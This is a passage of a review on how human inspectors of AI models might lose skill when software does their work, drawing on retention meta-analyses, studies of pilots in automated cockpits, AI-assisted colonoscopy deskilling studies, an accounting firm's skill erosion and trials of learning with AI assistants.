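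Tatel later repeated the analysis on studies from the same period, but only for skills with a physical component, such as typing or giving first aid. The table shows both sets of figures, with the number of results behind each in brackets. Tatel's column covers accuracy only.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, physical skills |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
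| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| Over a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

(Arthur and colleagues counted tests on the same day separately and found no loss.) The losses are large, but they don't grow steadily. The loss appears larger at two weeks than at two months only because the rows contain different tasks, and some contain hardly any studies. The figure most often quoted from Arthur and colleagues, a loss of 1.4 after more than a year, comes from their abstract. Their table gives 1.27, and both figures are based on three results.

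Skill loss also varied with the type of task and how it was scored. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. The average loss was 1.00 when researchers scored accuracy and 0.32 when they scored speed. Testing AI models is cognitive work in which accuracy matters most, so an inspector's skill seems likely to fade faster than most.

I would not carry those numbers straight over, though, and neither should an inspectorate.

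Laboratory studies produced 88% of the results, and some of their tasks, such as memorising nonsense syllables, have little in common with a job. Tatel found that people kept their accuracy better on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and saw signs that they also kept complex skills better than simple ones. Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, looked only at training relevant to organisations and found a much smaller average loss, 0.38. After more than a day of disuse, the losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relationship to how long the disuse lasted. A moderate loss is therefore a safer guess for inspectors than the steep ones in the table, but none of these researchers studied people who read transcripts or build harnesses.

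When researchers retested people in conditions that differed from those of their training, the average loss was 2.07, compared with 0.94 when the conditions were the same. The larger figure is based on only four results, but it suggests that even a change of setting can reduce performance more than months of disuse. An inspector who returns to a new harness and a new kind of model faces a much bigger change than that.

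### Extra practice and occasional practice

Trainers can slow decay through overlearning, which means continuing to practise after the first error-free attempt. If a trainee's tenth attempt is the first without errors, five more count as 50% overlearning. Earlier reviewers thought overlearning was the most important influence on retention, and a 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell, Willis and Copper found a moderate benefit. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but they knew the amount of overlearning for just 30 of their results, and it varied little between them. They also suspect that much of what is called overlearning is ordinary learning, since people keep improving after they stop making mistakes.

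The veteran has in effect overlearned for years. Most of the people in these studies had only just learned the task, so they probably lost more skill than she would. Their losses may be closer to those of a recruit who finishes an apprenticeship and then goes straight to supervising software. An inspectorate could reasonably have him run many more evaluations by hand than he needs to pass.

Occasional use also appears to help. In Tatel's data, people who had some chance to perform the skill during the gap lost accuracy more slowly, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month. An earlier retention test counted as such a chance, so regular assessments of inspectors might preserve some of the skill they measure. Tatel found no clear benefit for speed, and the data compare people from different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

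### An illustrative decay curve

A simple formula shows what disuse might mean for an inspectorate's timetable:

R = exp(−t/T)

R is the share of the skill that remains, t is the time without practice, and T sets how slowly the skill fades. If 70% remains after 4 months, T = −4/ln 0.7, or about 11 months. After a year, which is three periods of 4 months, about 34% remains (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343). To keep its staff at 80% or above, an inspectorate would have to give them enough practice every two and a half months to restore the full skill.

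The 70% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If 80% remained after 4 months, about half would remain after a year, and if 60% remained, only about a fifth would.

The shape of the curve matters as much. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of Tatel's work, combines 1,344 effect sizes. It estimates that people lose half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for measures that mix the two. The assumed curve reaches half after nearly 8 months, which is at least plausible for physical skills. But Tatel fitted straight lines, which predict that people keep about 20% of their gains in accuracy after a year and none soon after 15 months.

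Earlier reviewers had described skill as falling steeply and then levelling off. Arthur and colleagues meant to test this, but their data were too uneven. There is a hint of the same pattern in Tatel's lines, which start below the level people reached at the end of training, as if some skill disappears quickly and the rest slowly. Long gaps are also rare in the data Tatel analysed, where nearly half of all gaps were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year.

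The assumed shape of the decay curve makes a large practical difference. If a skill has fallen to 70% after 4 months, 10% remains after a year if the decline is linear and 34% if it is exponential. If 40% of the skill is permanent and only the rest fades exponentially, about 48% remains. An inspectorate that tested its staff once, after 4 months, could not tell which pattern applied. It would have to test some of them again after a year, preferably people it had not tested in between, since a test in between would itself have been practice.

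## What happened to pilots' skills in automated cockpits

Most studies of disuse follow people who stop doing a task altogether. An inspector who supervised automated tests would still work every day, but some of her skills would go unused. Airline pilots already work like this. They fly hundreds of hours a year, but computers do most of the steering, navigation and fault-finding. Researchers can put these pilots in a simulator, switch off the automation and see what they can still do.

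### Sixteen pilots without their computers

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, studied 16 working pilots of the Boeing 747-400, a large airliner. Seven captains and nine first officers volunteered. They had flown 17,844 hours on average, including 623 in the past year. They had spent 73% of their flying time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a route that the pilots enter before departure. They had flown the rest, roughly 4,800 hours on average, in aircraft without one, so they had once done the computer's work themselves.

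The pilots flew in and out of Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. A second pilot, working for the researchers, did any task the participant gave him but offered no advice and pointed out no problems.

The researchers tested hand-flying at different levels of help. With the most help, the autopilot flew the aircraft. With less, the pilot moved the controls but followed the flight director, a display that calculates the control movements needed. With the least, the pilot had only the basic instruments. An error meant straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or far enough off course to push the course indicator to the end of its scale.

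While arriving at the airport, the pilots went off course only once in 96 hand-flown assignments. They missed 10% of their altitude assignments when flying by hand, compared with 2% on autopilot. They had more trouble with the missed approach, the climb away from the runway after a pilot abandons a landing. During this climb, they strayed from the assigned speed in 2 of 32 cases with the flight director and 12 of 32 without it. (A sentence in the paper reverses these two conditions, but the table is clear.) Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

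Casner and colleagues conclude that hand-flying skills were mostly intact, with some rust. This is a fair description of the arrival and approach but a generous one of the missed approach, when a pilot has many things to do at once.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight management computer. They had to use radio beacons on the ground, as all of them had once learned to do and none still practised. All but one tuned the equipment correctly, and all but one reached the beacon. Their difficulties came later, when they had to keep track of where they were and prepare for the next step:

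- Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude that they had just read aloud from the chart.
- Four did not set the final course printed on the chart.
- Seven misplaced the missed approach point, where a pilot who still can't see the runway must climb away. Four of them passed two or more nautical miles to the east of it, and the other three announced it at least three miles too early or too late.
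- Three went below the minimum permitted altitude.
- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

Only one pilot avoided all of these errors. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, so Casner and colleagues attribute the errors to a failure to consult the chart, work out the aircraft's position and decide what had to happen next.

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that normally show the crew what has failed. In the first two, an altimeter lagged behind the true altitude and a heading indicator pointed the wrong way, but other instruments in the cockpit gave the correct readings. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong in the same way, so the crew could not find the true speed by comparing displays.

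| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their heading |
| All airspeed readings | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not follow up. All five who failed to check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude. Seven of the 11 who did check also left it, perhaps because they looked too late. Identifying the airspeed problem was not enough to prevent a near stall, since 15 pilots identified it and 15 came close to stalling. At the first stall warning, 14 correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning between four and 13 times.

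### Wandering thoughts and rehearsed failures

Pilots are supposed to follow what the computers do, which might keep their navigation skills fresh. To check whether they were following, an experimenter asked them roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% with the flight director and 7% with only the basic instruments. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, describes a companion study from the same simulator sessions and reports that designers had meant automation to give pilots more time to plan ahead, but that pilots' minds sometimes wandered instead during uneventful periods.

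Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors. The correlation (r) was .56, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Variation in wandering thoughts was associated with about 31% of the variation in errors (.56 squared). For the airspeed fault, the correlation between wandering thoughts and the number of stall warnings was .76. Casner and colleagues found no such relationship for hand-flying.

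They suggest that a pilot who follows along with the computer keeps practising navigation mentally, while one who thinks about other things gradually loses the skill. This is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. A pilot who was tired or bored that day might both daydream and miss a turn without having lost any skill. A pilot who had always been weak at navigation might have stopped trying to follow along. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation for navigation errors could lie between about .09 and .83.

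Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. This is the most awkward result for anyone designing a training programme. Casner and colleagues think that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. In normal service, the warning system also identifies many faults and displays a recommended response. A crew that has rehearsed the response then knows what to do, but in this experiment the pilots had to identify the fault themselves.

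The result does not show that drills are useless, because a comparison of seven pilots with nine could easily miss a real benefit, and "at least sometimes" could mean one exercise years ago. The result fits Bainbridge's advice to confront trainees with unexpected events. Other simulator experiments support that advice, because pilots in them coped better with surprises after unpredictable and varied training.

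### Whether the skills had faded

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure a decline. They also had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, and such pilots might also have misplaced the missed approach point at a strange airport with an unhelpful colleague. With only 16 volunteers, an error made by seven of them could have a true rate of about 20% to 70% among similar pilots, and volunteers may differ from other pilots.

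The comparison between hand-flying and navigation has another weakness. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but none practised navigating with radio beacons. The pilots may have navigated worse partly because they had practised navigation less, not only because that kind of skill fades faster.

An older experiment avoids some of these problems. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), in *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills*, trained two groups in a flight simulator, gave one group twice as much training as the other, and tested both again after four months without practice. Both groups forgot a substantial part of the procedures, which are sequences of separate actions. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, reports that emergency procedures were among those that suffered most. Both groups could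 still control the aircraft's speed, altitude and course almost as well as before, and any losses were too small to matter in real flying. The group with more training performed better throughout.

These people had only just learned the task and then stopped practising completely, while the 747 pilots were still flying almost every week. The two studies therefore have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some evidence that control holds up better than procedures or planning. Gawron also describes an experiment by Sitterley and Berge on controlling a spacecraft, in which performance of procedures had deteriorated strongly after one month, while continuous control declined only moderately in the first three months.

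How well people retain a skill without practice may depend more on how the task is organised than on whether it involves thinking or movement. Gardlin and Sitterley (1972), in *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a review for NASA, reject the idea that these are two distinct kinds of task. In steering, each movement follows naturally from the last, while a procedure may be a list of steps with little to connect them. If this is right, people should remember a well-organised procedure much better than an arbitrary one. In one study that Gawron reports, people learned to run a painting line with 83 steps in a fixed order and 24 numerical settings, and 70 days without practice had no significant effect on their performance.

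Other researchers have found larger losses in hand-flying skill than Casner and colleagues did. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator after their regular licence check. He gave them a hard task, with one engine shut down, no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, and cloud so low that they had to abandon the landing. Examiners rated 22% of them tolerable but notably weaker than the rest, although none had failed the licence check.

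Recent practice was significantly related to 12 of the about 74 measures of performance that Ebbatson examined, whereas a pilot's total flying hours were not significantly related to any. Three or four measures would look significant by chance alone. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month kept their airspeed steadier on the way down (r = −.44 between the number of approaches and the variation in speed, after allowing for total hours). However, pilots who handle an aircraft well may choose to fly by hand more often, so the practice may be partly a result of the skill.

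*Flying the Needles* (2016) reports on 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew an approach by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Airlines' schedules determine much of how often a long-haul pilot lands, so this difference in practice depends less on pilots' own choices. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or the time since flight school. In a smaller study, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. On all five they performed below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate, though they believed they were still highly skilled.

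The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Ebbatson recorded small control movements during a difficult manoeuvre, while Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation, mostly during ordinary flying. Hand-flying seems to suffer without recent practice, but pilots can usually still keep the aircraft within its limits.

Recent writers still rely on these experiments, not always accurately. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, proposes a training schedule based on a formula for exponential decay. He cites Casner's experiment for a decline of about 30% in cognitive flying skills over four months without practice. The experiment could not have produced that figure, because nobody in it stopped flying or took the test twice. A loss of 30% in four months is therefore an assumption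 for pilots as well as for inspectors.

### What accidents can show about lost skill

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and in less than five minutes the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people aboard. The sensors had failed much as those in Casner's simulator did, and the crew also had trouble interpreting the readings.

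The official French investigation of the accident, which published its final report in 2012, found that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. People often cite the accident as proof that automation erodes pilots' skills, but for these tasks the problem was closer to a skill the co-pilots had never acquired than to one they had lost.

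Shock may also have contributed. According to a study published by EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, startled pilots can abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Accident investigators cannot separate the effects of shock from lost skill, because they cannot test the same crew again under calm conditions.

Even when investigators blame poor hand-flying, they may be unable to say what caused it. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport in England by hand because the weather was good. They forgot to select a setting on the flight computer, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend. When they noticed, they switched the flight director off and continued on basic instruments. The pilot could not keep the approach steady, lost too much speed and struck the runway with the tail. British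 investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and called the pilot's manual skill inadequate. They would have needed a record of how well he used to fly to show that this skill had declined.

Accident counts don't show how much skill pilots have lost. Leonidov collected 73 cases from 2010 to 2024 in which airliners left their intended flight path because the crew lost control. Reports on 41 of them cited poor manual flying, slow recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or wrong control movements. That category doesn't separate lost skill from confusion, surprise and poor initial training, and the count leaves out flights on which pilots took over and nothing went wrong.

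### What regulators did, and whether it worked

Aviation regulators have long used recency rules, which allow pilots to do something only if they have practised it within a set period. In the United States, pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight, provided they carry no passengers. To fly on instruments, they must have practised in the past six months, either in flight or in an approved simulator. Casner and colleagues trace this stricter limit to early research on how quickly cognitive skills fade. Pilots who go a full year without meeting the instrument requirement must pass a check with an instructor.

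Airline pilots face further checks. Leonidov, who works for VietJet Air, describes simulator and line checks for American crews under the Federal Aviation Administration, and checks every 12 months under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. He objects that neither regulator requires manual flying practice more often than these checks. The checks include only short stretches of hand-flying, and examiners do not consistently grade it separately from managing the automation. A pilot can therefore pass each year with little practice in between, as the weaker pilots in Ebbatson's sample had.

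For the rest of the year, regulators mostly rely on advice. In 2013 EASA recommended that airlines include manual flying in regular training and encouraged pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allowed. The FAA gave similar advice that year, and in 2017 it recommended that airlines allow and even encourage pilots to disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe and practical. Leonidov adds that since 2019 pilots have also had to train in preventing and recovering from a loss of control. A possible drawback of this training is that, to practise recovering from a stall, pilots may have to continue past warnings that they should obey at once on a real flight.

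Nobody seems to have shown directly that this advice made pilots more skilful. The experiments by Casner's team and Ebbatson took place too early to measure its effect. Strauch noted that accidents have become rarer, but aircraft, procedures and training all changed over the same years. Leonidov accepts that it is difficult to isolate the effect of fading manual skill on accident rates, and isolating the effect of a bulletin asking pilots to practise would be harder still.

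There is better evidence that practice itself helps. In one American trial, instrument pilots who had two practice sessions over six months, in either a simulator or a PC-based trainer, then did significantly better on a check flight in a real aeroplane than pilots who had not practised. A cheap device was enough to preserve some skill, at least over six months and for the manoeuvres tested.

Token practice may not be enough over longer periods. Gawron describes a 1967 comparison of American military pilots by Caines and Danoff. Some had regular flying duties, and others flew only to stay proficient. The second group had more deficiencies, in skills ranging from take-off to navigation and tactics, and those who had flown this way for two years or more had the most. They did worst at tasks that required taking in a lot of information while controlling the aircraft. The two groups may have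 differed in other ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that a few scheduled hours can replace regular work.

An organisation could also let skills lapse and retrain people when it needs them. A 1973 opinion survey of army aviators suggested that excusing them from flying and giving them refresher training later would produce better-qualified pilots at lower cost, but it did not test their performance. Retraining can be quick. In a study of commercial pilots that Gawron cites, proficiency declined for about five and a half years after certification, but the pilots regained it with 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air. This approach only works if somebody knows in advance that the skill will be needed, and an airline crew does not know this.

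### What carries over to inspectors

Starting a familiar evaluation and reading its score are the parts of AI testing most like tuning a radio beacon. An inspector could probably still do both after a year of supervising software, especially with a well-organised checklist. The pilots did worst at tasks that resemble harder parts of testing, such as working out why a model keeps stopping at the same step, deciding what to run next, and noticing that two records disagree. The studies of pilots suggest that people lose these abilities sooner than the routine ones, but the evidence for this comes mainly from novices in simulators and a few airline pilots who had no earlier test results for comparison.

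Many of the 747 pilots failed to check a second instrument, and some who did may have checked too late. Inspectors would have more time, so an inspectorate could require such a check before it released a finding. But the check could fail if the same fault affected both sources. During the airspeed fault, fifteen pilots looked at other instruments, but every airspeed display showed the same wrong speed. Two scorers that read the same incomplete transcript could likewise agree on a wrong score, and an inspector would need to understand how the test works to suspect the error.

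The kind of practice matters too. Most of the 747 pilots kept up their hand-flying by following the flight director, and Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps a pilot's instrument scanning sharp, because the display already shows the pilot what to do. An inspector who reruns an evaluation from a script that an agent wrote would get similarly limited practice. He would learn more from repairing a broken test with no script and no hint of what was wrong, and an assessor would learn more about him by watching how he did it. The six months in the American rule for instrument flying would be only a starting guess for how often inspectors need such practice.

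## Evidence from medicine, accounting and programming

An inspector of AI models would mostly look through records and decide whether something in them is wrong. This is closer to the work of doctors who search medical images and accountants who check ledgers than to the work of pilots. Researchers have studied doctors and accountants after software took over part of their job. They have also run trials in which programmers and students learned something new with AI help.

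### Nineteen doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge these doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software can mark suspected growths on the video screen. Across 20 randomised trials, it raised the rate by about 8 percentage points.

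*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided colonoscopies from the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres installed AI software at the end of 2021. After installation, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The comparison leaves out each centre's first 100 examinations, when the doctors were getting used to the software.

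The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In unaided examinations, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before installation and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Detection fell at all four centres, and the overall fall was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They do not claim that the doctors forgot what an adenoma looks like. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on, and another in which doctors detected less breast cancer on X-rays when they expected AI support.

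If this explanation is right, the doctors were making less effort but had not lost their skill. The data cannot show whether it is right, because they come from ordinary working days and not from an assessment.

### What else could explain the fall

The patients differed between the two periods. Those in the second were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. More of them were men, which should have raised the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall remained, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. They did not know why 37% of the patients had been examined.

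The doctors were also much busier in the second period, when the centres did 1,382 of these examinations, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left room for patients from the waiting list. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months.

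Doctors inspect the intestine mainly while they withdraw the camera, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no record of how long this took. If the doctors spent less time looking in the second period, this could explain much of the fall.

Critics have also objected that the study's other measures did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls difficult to square with genuine skill loss. But the average number of adenomas found per examination fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. This drop was not statistically significant because the measure varies so much between patients. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, but these are so rare that the data can't rule out a fall of nearly half.

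The results with the software on are harder to dismiss. In those 734 examinations, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3%, down from 28.4% without any help a few months earlier. An earlier randomised trial of the same device had found a relative gain of about 20%, which would have raised the rate to about 34%. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be chance. But if it is real, something had reduced detection whether the software was on or off. The cause could have been overwork, patients with fewer adenomas, or doctors searching less carefully than before.

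The journal printed several letters about the study. In one, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the intestine. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that better studies must determine whether the effect is genuine.

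### Studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is any growth on the lining, whether or not it is an adenoma.

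| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors each did about 180 examinations with AI and showed no significant change at any stage. The Polish analysis includes only about 39 examinations with AI per doctor, although it leaves out some that the doctors did. If AI quickly eroded experts' skill, the decline should have been at least as clear among the Norwegians.

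The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss, though. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The measure also excludes growths under 5 mm, which a less careful doctor might be most likely to miss. And the software did not help these six doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software. When they worked without it again, their results were about the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last. The final stage came on average about 17 months after the first, long enough that the doctors might have improved through practice alone. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so it cannot show whether the software held them back. Three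 of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final stage, too few to say much about them individually.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that had the software in half of its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 examinations with AI and the same number without it between 2021 and 2023. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the software arrived even improved in the rooms without it. The doctors moved between the two kinds of room, which gave them regular unaided practice, but this can't fully explain the difference from Poland, where the doctors also alternated.

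In the Japanese data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and only 16 in the rooms with it. Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggest that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so AI would have made little difference to finding them, and that the patients in the two groups probably differed in some unmeasured way. If Henry and East are right, an inspector who followed an AI reader's flags could similarly report more faults than before and still miss the important one.

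Beginners may even benefit from training with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better quality measures in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with it, but they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. The colonoscopy studies do not establish that experts search less carefully after working with AI, though this may well be true. A planner should not use the six-point fall to estimate how fast skill fades.

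### The accountants who could not work without their software

A company has to spread the cost of each machine or building it owns over the years it uses the asset. Under the simplest method, a machine that costs €100,000 and lasts ten years adds €10,000 a year to the company's costs. Someone has to correct the records when the company sells the machine early or finds that it has lost value. Software can do most of this fixed-asset accounting.

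*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting company that had come to depend on such software. Managers chose to stop using it during a major reorganisation. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the accountants then could not complete the task, which caused major problems for clients. The managers would hardly have removed the software if they had known how much the staff depended on it.

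Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a loop:

1. The software works, so the staff rely on it.
2. Reliance makes people complacent, both the accountants and the organisation around them.
3. Complacent accountants pay less attention to what the software is doing, to keeping up their own knowledge, and to whether the results are right.
4. Their skill erodes, which leaves them more dependent on the software.

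The loop can continue for years because the reports still look right. An accountant who rarely works out a figure himself has few chances to discover that he no longer can. His manager sees finished accounts and gives him credit for work that the software did. Checking the results might expose the problem, but complacency weakens the habit of checking. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues warn that workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge the loss of skill. In an earlier paper about what may be the same case, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) call this "latent deskilling" because it becomes apparent only when the company discontinues the system.

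Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that organisations have to let obsolete skills go if they want the benefits of automation. Losing skills is harmful when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand. Inspectors would be in that position if they signed findings that an AI agent had produced. An inspectorate might also lose access to software that still works, for example if the supplier withdrew a model or a state refused to let a rival's AI run tests on its territory.

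A case study of one company can show that such a loss is possible and suggest how it happened, but it can't show how common it is. Researchers are less likely to study companies that switched off their software without trouble. The word "erosion" also implies that the accountants once had the skill, but some of them may never have done the task by hand.

### Learning with an AI assistant

Trials with learners give clearer evidence of cause because researchers randomly assign who may use AI. In a 2026 trial, Shen and Tamkin had professional software engineers learn a new library, a package of ready-made code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews such trials, reports that engineers with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. The effect size was 0.738, so if scores were normally distributed, the average engineer with AI did worse than about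 77% of those without it. The engineers with AI did not finish the task significantly faster.

Shen and Tamkin then studied recordings of the engineers' screens. Those who stayed engaged with the problem while using the assistant tended to preserve their learning, while those who delegated the work to it tended not to. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and someone who asks for an explanation may be more curious or already understand more than someone who asks for finished code. The trial therefore shows that access to AI reduced learning under these conditions, but not that telling engineers to stay engaged would have prevented the loss.

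Other trials reached mixed results:

- Fan and colleagues (2025) gave some of 117 participants ChatGPT for an essay. Their essays improved, but they gained no more knowledge than the others, and they monitored their own work less.
- Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested 211 people under supervision. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of this gain was still there a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.
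- A set of trials with 1,222 participants found that AI help improved performance at the time but harmed it afterwards, by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

The overall effects differ in direction, but three of these research teams noticed much the same pattern. People who had the AI do the work learned less than people who used it to understand the work. This agreement makes the explanation more credible, although none of the teams randomised how people used the AI.

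The result applies most directly to an inspectorate's recruits. A recruit who asks an agent to build every harness may produce working tests from the first week and still be unable to repair one. The result also matters for veterans whose skills are out of date. Shen and Tamkin's participants were professionals learning an unfamiliar tool, much as an experienced inspector would have to when a new kind of AI model appeared. If she lets an agent handle whatever is new to her, she may not learn the new skills, even though her older ones are intact.

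### What surveys add

Surveys cover more kinds of work, but they mostly record what people believe about themselves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025), who asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. They may have become careless, or they may have sensibly checked less where the AI was reliable.

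Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, with 21 to 36 people each time. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. In the last survey, participants solved 95% of the easiest problems and 48% of the most complex. Because these scores compare easy problems with hard ones rather than earlier performance with later, they aren't evidence that skill declined. The study also had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show whether anyone's ability changed.

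Older tools give some reason for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. But a student with a calculator still has to decide which calculation to do. An AI agent that reads a transcript and returns a verdict takes over much more of the thinking, so these findings may not apply to it.

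### How far each study can be trusted

The table ranks the main studies by how well their design can show that AI caused a loss. The last column gives the kind of loss each study examines, because even a well-designed study may not be relevant to other kinds.

| Study | Design | What it supports | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Randomised trial | AI help can reduce what people learn from a new task | Skill never acquired |
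| Pedersen and colleagues | Planned comparison before, during and after AI, not randomised | Experts need not lose much after AI is removed | Tested for skill decay and found none |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before-and-after comparison from existing records | Unaided detection fell after AI arrived, for uncertain reasons | Possibly skill decay, more plausibly reduced effort |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | Case study of one company | An organisation can lose a skill without noticing | Probably skill decay, perhaps mixed with skill never acquired |
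| Lee and colleagues | Survey | People who trust AI more report thinking less critically | None, though it may reflect reduced effort |

Like Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues planned their study in advance and found no decline, but they did not take the software away from anyone.

The best evidence therefore concerns people who are still learning. None of these researchers randomly assigned experts to work with AI for months and then tested them without it, as would be needed to settle the question raised by the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in random order.

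None of the studies measured outdated skill. The doctors looked for the same growths throughout, and the accountants had to do a task their profession had long known how to do.

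## What the skill of testing an AI model consists of

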